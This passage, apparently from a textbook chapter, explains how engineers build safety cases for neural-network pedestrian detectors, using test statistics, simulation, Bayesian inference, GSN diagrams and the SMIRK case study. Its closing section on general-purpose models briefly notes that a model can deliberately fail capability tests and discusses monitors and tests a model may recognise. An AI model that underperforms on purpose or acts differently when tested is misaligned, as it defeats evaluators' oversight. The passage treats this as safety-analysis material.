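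The choice of weight needs justification. A better weight might also depend on whether the person is in the car's path and how fast the car would hit them. Willers and colleagues would also treat a miss as more serious if it lasts for several consecutive frames, and would accept a miss if the detector signals low confidence and the rest of the car can handle the situation safely. Abrecht and colleagues describe work in which Lyssenko and colleagues build a test set from the pedestrian interactions that matter for driving.

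A weighted score also shows how few of the trials are relevant. Even if a detector missed none of the 100 people at 10 metres, the formula would support only the claim that its miss rate at that distance is below 3%, however many distant people were in the test.

### Covering the code

Engineers measure the code coverage of hand-written software at several levels. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once during testing. Branch coverage also requires the tests to take each decision both ways. Aviation's strictest level also requires them to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. If the tests never reach the code that handles a closing speed of zero, the coverage report will show that this code never ran.

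Processing a single image runs nearly all of a neural network's code. It usually covers the branches too, because the only decision in a ReLU layer is whether each unit's sum is positive, and it is for some units and not for others. A team can therefore reach full statement and branch coverage with one image and still know almost nothing about which people the network misses. A good network differs from a bad one in its weights, which the program treats as data.

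In their 2017 system DeepXplore, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. DeepXplore altered images to increase this share and to make several networks disagree, and found thousands of wrong answers. In their tests, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of a network's code but activated fewer than 34% of its units, so neuron coverage seemed to leave useful room for more tests.

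The tiny network from the worked training example shows why activating every unit is a weak goal. With its starting weights, the network correctly classifies the input (1, 2) as a pedestrian, and both hidden units are active. This one test therefore gives 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. The network misses the pedestrian at (1, 5), where both units are also active, so adding the test that exposes this fault would not increase coverage.

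Experiments on real networks were also discouraging. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues found no strong relation between a set of natural test images' coverage and the number of them that were misclassified. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that tests altered to increase neuron coverage found fewer defects. The altered images also became less natural, and the networks' wrong answers concentrated on fewer classes. DeepXplore's success may have come more from making networks disagree than from covering their units. Coverage of situations, such as the share of planned combinations of light, weather and posture that appear in the test data, is easier to connect to a hazard than neuron coverage is.

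### Testing in simulation

A simulator can produce a dangerous situation in every run, so the team doesn't have to wait for one. To turn the results into a failure rate for the road, the team has to correct for how often each situation really occurs. Let p(i) be the probability of situation i on the road, q(i) its probability in the simulator, and F(i) 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate is then the average over n simulated runs

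(1/n) Σᵢ F(i) · p(i)/q(i)

If the simulator makes people run out from behind parked vans 1,000 times as often as they do in real traffic, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure. Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in 2023 that a method of this kind, which learned to generate dangerous traffic, made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The faster method also assumes that the team knows p(i) and that the simulated situation affects the system as the real one would. If people run out ten times as often as the team thinks, its estimate for that situation is ten times too low. Willers and colleagues warn that synthetic images can look realistic to people even when their pixel values differ enough from those of real images to make the test meaningless.

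A team can check this by recreating recorded encounters in the simulator and comparing the detector's outputs on the recorded and simulated versions. It should look separately at the people the detector missed on the road, because a simulator that reproduces only the successes would make the detector look safer than it is. Simulators are attractive for testing rare situations, but those situations have the fewest recordings to compare.

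These doubts matter less when the result is bad. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even if this estimate were ten times too high, the system would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver and wouldn't be ready for the road. Waymo reports that in simulations of a set of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the other driver's role. This is encouraging, but the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers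 have had, so they can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

### Adding earlier evidence

Before road testing begins, a car's developers already have a good deal of evidence from earlier tests, reviews and proofs of local robustness. The zero-failure formula uses none of it. Bayesian statistics can include it through a prior, which describes how probable each failure rate seemed before the road test. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a neural network, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result far too optimistic.

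Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues use in their framework, needs only part of a prior. An assessor might state with confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the worst result. To claim that the failure rate is at most a higher value p, after n trials without a failure, the calculation works as follows:

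1. The worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that the statement allows.
2. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the system isn't good enough but has the best chance of passing the test anyway.
3. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that the rate is at most p:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Let p be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and let ε be a hundredth of that. These are the failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers:

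| Initial confidence θ | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* also gives a figure of 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND study. The reduction comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence, θ. An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost as many test miles as RAND calculated, and one who starts at 95% needs none, so arguing that the car is safe requires justifying the choice of θ.

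Zhao and colleagues want to derive this initial confidence from evidence about each stage of development, but there is no accepted way to turn robustness proofs and test scores into a number like 90%. They divide a network's error into a part that better design and training could remove and a part that no classifier could avoid, for instance because people disagree about the right label. An assessor might therefore be somewhat confident that the first part is zero, but not that the network never fails.

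The method also needs many more miles than the alternatives when failures occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* finds that, in an example with 43 deaths, it needs 10 to 20 times as many as the other methods compared. This is because the deaths make the very low fatality rate that the assessor believed in implausible, and the worst-case prior puts most of the remaining probability on the rates that most weaken the safety claim.

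Like the zero-failure formula, conservative Bayesian inference in its published form assumes that trials are independent and that the system and its surroundings don't change. Dependence between trials matters for video even when failures are rare, because 150 nearly identical frames provide little more evidence than one. Zhao and colleagues mention a common belief that dependence matters little in such cases, though they ask for more research. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to dependent trials and finds that a self-driving car needs more additional testing if its failures are consecutive. Other extensions allow for a changing failure rate, which could let a team carry some confidence over from one version of a detector to the next, but the team would first have to justify its claim about how similar the two versions are.

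## Building a safety argument around a deep neural network

Test results, robustness certificates, heat maps and confidence scores each support a narrow claim about a detector, but a safety case has to support a conclusion about the whole car. To get there, engineers divide the conclusion into smaller claims until they have evidence relevant to each one, and they design the rest of the car so that fewer of those claims depend on the network.

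### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety argument can run to hundreds of pages, and when it is written as prose, readers soon lose track of which evidence supports which claim. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to draw such arguments as diagrams.

| Element | Shape | Example for the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | rectangle | The detector finds people early enough |
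| Strategy | parallelogram | Argue separately for day and night |
| Solution | circle | The report of the night tests |
| Context | rounded rectangle | The ODD |
| Assumption | oval marked A | The headlights work |
| Justification | oval marked J | Why day and night are the right division |

Solid-headed arrows run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to context, assumptions and justifications. Every branch should end in a solution. If one doesn't, a small diamond under its last goal marks that goal as undeveloped.

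Readers can easily spot missing evidence in such a diagram, but not a bad inference. An engineer can draw an arrow from "the detector is good enough for the road" to "the detector found 98% of people in the tests", and the notation doesn't require them to show that the tests resembled real road conditions.

### SMIRK: claims and requirements

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* contains a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish companies and research institutes built the system in a two-year project.

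SMIRK's radar first finds an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the software passes the current camera image to the detector, a network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector reports a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether the contents of the box drawn around the pedestrian resemble the training images. Hand-written rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't in mid-air. The car brakes only if all these checks pass.

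The team deliberately chose a very small ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, the sun overhead, clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Condensed, the top of the argument looks like this:

- Goal: the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD.
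  - Assumption: the hazard analysis gave it the right requirements.
  - Strategy: translate those requirements into specific ones for the model.
    - Goal: it identifies pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds. Solution: the test results.
    - Goal: it rejects inputs that don't resemble its training data. Solution: the autoencoder and the rules around it.
    - Goal: the translation is valid. Solution: the record of a formal inspection.

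The middle two goals correspond to two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the outcome may well be fatal, but the team judged that the driver can usually still brake. Needless braking can also be fatal, and the driver can almost never counteract it.

The team then took the 93% detection rate in the table below from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that it worked for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of injuries. The component must also locate people to within 50 centimetres and process ten images per second. The robustness requirements cover people of any size and appearance, but only if they are upright, so the safety claim does not cover someone lying in the road.

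### SMIRK: results

The simulator had eight human figures, and the team used none of them in more than one data set. The team trained the detector and the autoencoder on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids that the car should not brake for. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the verification tests.

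| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team concluded that the component met every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. The specification allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss, while the results table applies a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, the component meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

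On its own, the detector made too many false detections, about half of them on pyramids, so the system needed the autoencoder, which rejected every pyramid. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection removed. All the added misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker, whose miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The autoencoder probably rejected him because his clothes, like the pyramids, were unlike its training data. In its log of erroneous behaviour, the team recorded problems with half-hidden people, distant children and the autoencoder's results at close range, but did not mention construction workers.

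SMIRK also permanently treats an object as an anomaly after rejecting it once, so one bad frame can switch off emergency braking for a person. The defence of this design is that the driver can still brake, so the same monitor would be very hard to justify in a car without an attentive driver.

The team next tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly slowed the car before it hit them, although the component had met its requirements. In 13 scenarios with cones and other shapes, the car never braked. The team repeated all the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% and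 reported that these passed too. By the zero-failure formula, 50 pedestrian runs without a failure to brake support a failure rate below about 6%, but only if the runs represent real traffic, and the team did not choose them for that purpose.

The team reports other limits. Little varies in the simulated scenes apart from the clouds, so the detector has trained on very few things that aren't people. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. SMIRK switches off the autoencoder within 10 metres because it couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people at that range. The team warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and reports that its industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability.

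### Fourteen concerns as a checklist

A safety case can have a solution under every goal and still leave out a known weakness. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, compiled fourteen "safety concerns" that a team can check its argument against. They fall into four groups according to where the problem originates:

- **Open world:** nobody can specify the ODD in full detail, the data does not cover it, and it changes over time.
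- **Data:** information leaks between data sets, labels are wrong, the data is biased, and it differs from what the car's sensors will record.
- **Network:** decisions made in training have side effects, uncertainty estimates are unreliable, the network is brittle, and people can't understand how it reaches its outputs.
- **Evaluation:** what people intend, specify and implement can differ, common metrics ignore safety, and nobody knows what the network will do in rare cases.

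The open-world and evaluation concerns apply to any component of an automated driving system, while the other two groups are specific to deep learning. Abrecht and colleagues keep remedies out of the list of concerns because remedies usually have to be adapted to each system, and because one remedy can address several concerns. Combining sensors, for instance, can help with adversarial patches, flickering detections and uncertainty.

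SMIRK's safety case is older than this version of the list. Checking it against eight of the concerns gives the following:

| Concern | Evidence in SMIRK's case | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ODD | 4,928 scripted scenarios varying distance, angle and speed | only eight human figures |
| Change over time | the simulator stays the same | real roads don't |
| Leakage | different figures in each data set; separate testers | all sets share the same simulated scenery |
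| Label quality | the simulator draws exact boxes | one stray pixel can enlarge a box and turn a sensible detection into an error |
| Uncertainty | an autoencoder flags unfamiliar inputs | it also flags construction workers |
| Brittleness | limits on misses in neighbouring frames; random changes to scenarios | no fog or sensor noise; attacks are out of scope |
| Metrics that ignore safety | separate results by distance, speed, sex and age | limits count images, not people hit |
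| Rare cases | every pair of settings tested | combinations of three or more settings mostly untested |

For each doubt, the team needs to decide whether to collect more evidence, change the design, restrict the ODD, or argue that the remaining risk is small. SMIRK's narrow ODD removes several doubts at once, but they would return if the system were to be used on real roads.

### Designs that ask less of the network

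**A narrower ODD** removes situations the detector can't handle, but the car must then recognise when it is leaving the ODD and have a safe fallback. A map, a clock or a light sensor can enforce limits on roads and daylight. A limit such as "at most one pedestrian" is no help, because the car would need a reliable pedestrian detector to enforce it. The SMIRK team found that an autoencoder given the whole image showed promise at noticing nightfall or heavy fog. It couldn't pick out a cone on the road because the difference was too small against the background, so the team gave it only the part of the image inside the detector's bounding box.

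**Independent sensors** can cover for one another, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose again that a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 100, and that each also mistakes one object in 1,000 for a person. If their errors are independent:

| The car brakes when | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| either reports a person | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| both report a person | about 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

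SMIRK follows the second rule, which protects against needless braking at the cost of more misses. The first rule protects pedestrians, but only as far as the errors really are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera missed)

A team can estimate the last factor by collecting cases where the camera missed a person and counting how often the lidar did too. If the lidar found all of the first 30 people, the zero-failure formula supports only a claim that it misses fewer than about 10% of the people the camera misses. Supporting a claim of 1%, the rate expected if the sensors failed independently, takes about 300 camera misses, or about 30,000 encounters with people. ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two elements developed to ASIL B, provided the elements are sufficiently independent. That condition would be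 hard to meet with two networks trained on the same images.

**A simple checker with authority to stop** moves much of the argument from the network to code that people can read. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the general pattern in 2001: a complex controller runs the system until a simple, well-understood one has to take over. In a car, the checker might calculate the stopping distance

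d = v·t + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 14 metres per second, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, d is 21 metres. The checker brakes if the lidar finds anything solid in the car's path within that distance, whatever the detector calls it.

The checker needs to detect the hazard independently of the network. SMIRK's hand-written rules run only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so they can cancel braking but never start it. A checker also has to be right often enough to be trusted to intervene, because braking unnecessarily, such as for a plastic bag, is dangerous too. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's factory-fitted braking could have served as the checker if Uber had not disabled it.

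**A fallback** is what the car does once it has detected a problem. It needs a safe state that the car can reach in time without the failed part. Stopping in lane may be safe on a quiet street, but not on a fast road with a lorry behind, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. If a driver takes five seconds to resume control, a car travelling at 14 metres per second covers 70 metres in that time. Handing over to the driver can therefore work when night is falling, but not when a pedestrian is 30 metres away.

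### Technology classes

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, published a technical report in 2024 that helps engineers judge how far existing safety standards can take them. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

1. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the component under existing functional safety standards.
2. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods for achieving them.
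3. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of properties and methods.

A separate scale describes how the technology is used, from making decisions within a safety function (level A1) to having no influence on safety (level D). The class depends on the application as well as the type of model. The tyre noise classifier, with its single readable prototype, is probably close to Class I. A pedestrian detector on SMIRK's country road is arguably in Class II, but a detector meant to find everyone in any city may belong in Class III. Adding a checker with its own sensor can allow engineers to make weaker claims about the detector.

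TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to add them. The series has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and all three were still drafts in 2025.

### Recording doubt about the argument

Engineers can be unsure about the argument as well as the car. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a method that keeps these doubts in a second argument, the confidence argument, and links it to the first at three kinds of point:

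- Asserted context: is the background information valid? For SMIRK, are eight figures an adequate description of the people on the road?
- Asserted solution: is the evidence sound and relevant? Did the testers apply the limit that the specification sets?
- Asserted inference: does the conclusion follow? Does finding people in 94% of images mean that the car will brake for them?

For each step in the safety argument, the team gives its reasons for believing it, lists the remaining doubts (called assurance deficits), and argues that these are too small to cause concern.

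The same work separates doubts that statistical methods can measure from those they can't. A confidence interval measures the doubt about the construction worker's miss rate. A deeper doubt is whether the evidence is complete, since the team can infer little about people in other unusual clothes from a precise miss rate for one worker. A still deeper doubt is which features of clothing affect the autoencoder's output. If the team doesn't know, it can at best rank its doubts by judgement. Some researchers use Bayesian statistics or related methods to combine all the doubts into a single probability that the argument is sound. These calculations need a confidence value for each part of the argument, and those values are uncertain and subjective.

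Doubts also change once a system is in use. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks and to check their earlier risk estimates. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose connecting the claims in a safety case to live measurements. Developers would update the case with one tool as results arrive, a regulator or accredited third party would check it with another, and a registry would keep each approved version. If a detector's case claimed a miss rate below 1% for people in work clothes and recordings from the road suggested 4%, the claim and every goal above it would lose their support. The team would still need people to label the recordings, because the detector's output doesn't show whom it missed.

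### Three positions

Some engineers would keep neural networks out of the most critical functions. The current software part of IEC 61508, from 2010, makes a narrower recommendation against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The case for exclusion is strong where a readable alternative exists, such as for shutting down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. But no hand-written program detects pedestrians with a camera nearly as well as a neural network, so excluding networks there would give up much of the protection that automatic braking offers.

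A second group would accept networks only under strict limits. The draft aviation standard allows them only up to DAL C, and SMIRK restricts the ODD. Companies have to keep to these limits under commercial pressure, though, and one that has sold a car for sunny country roads will soon want to sell it for towns.

A third group would judge the whole system by its results on the road. Waymo's record shows how persuasive this evidence can be for injuries that happen often enough to measure. But the evidence is only available after release, so it can't justify putting the first car on the road.

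For a pedestrian detector, the second position seems the most workable because it lets the team make a safety argument before release. The team can then use results from the road to decide whether to relax or tighten the limits.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to look instead for ways it could be unsafe.

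The best-known example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades. He still recommended keeping safety cases, in a shorter form, and renaming them "risk cases".

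Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes the search for failure. Reviewers write down defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and the team must rule out each one with evidence or record it as an open doubt. Confidence depends on how many defeaters the evidence has ruled out. This works only if the reviewers are independent and want to find problems.

SMIRK gives each side some support. Its team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, although one limit had changed from 1% to 3% and the monitor was rejecting construction workers. Anyone can find both problems because the team published the full argument and results. There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer than other methods do.

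### General-purpose models

A pedestrian detector has one task and an ODD that engineers can at least describe. A large language model has neither. Lee and colleagues give three reasons why traditional safety cases fit such models poorly:

1. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they can't list the hazards from a design.
2. There is often no established right answer to test against. Assessors then compare the model with current practice, which nobody may have assessed either.
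3. The supplier may update the model without the consent, or even the knowledge, of the organisation that wrote the safety case.

The second problem arises even in modest applications. Lee and colleagues give the example of a government system that evaluates tenders. If its safety case claimed that it was no worse than the officials who do the work now, the team would have to measure the officials' errors too. Agreement with the officials' past decisions would not be enough, since a model could agree with them by repeating their mistakes.

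Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out several kinds of safety argument for advanced models in 2024. One is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Developers support this by giving it dangerous tasks and showing that it fails. The argument no longer holds when a new model succeeds, and it is weaker if a model can fail on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra could when testers told it to. Another argument is that outside controls would stop the model even if it tried to do harm. As with the checker described earlier, these controls must not share the model's blind spots, so a second copy of the model is a poor monitor if it has the same ones. A third argument is that the model could cause harm but can be trusted not to. It depends most on understanding the model's inner workings and on tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests, and both are scarce.

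Developers can restore part of an ODD by restricting what a model can do. If an assistant can look up orders but not change them, its safety case doesn't have to rule out harmful changes to orders. Users can still type anything, so the inputs remain unrestricted.

Driving models that take spoken or written instructions combine the two situations. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) study vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and instructions into driving. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. The usual hazard analysis covers only dangerous events, so Yu and colleagues add safe events, in which the car should obey. They provide two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Each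 pattern divides its claim across nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

They applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator. This early work shows how to lay out such an argument but does not establish that SimLingo reliably rejects dangerous instructions. One reason they give for requiring it to accept safe instructions is that it would otherwise collect penalty points on the simulator's benchmark, which would matter little on a real road.

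Dividing the argument by manoeuvre still looks useful, because a car has a limited number of manoeuvres, while nobody can list every sentence a passenger might say. A hand-written checker could block reversing whenever a rear sensor detects something behind the car, whatever the passenger said. The safety case would then rely less on the model's understanding of language, although the model would still have to judge instructions that no simple rule covers, such as whether it is safe to overtake when asked.
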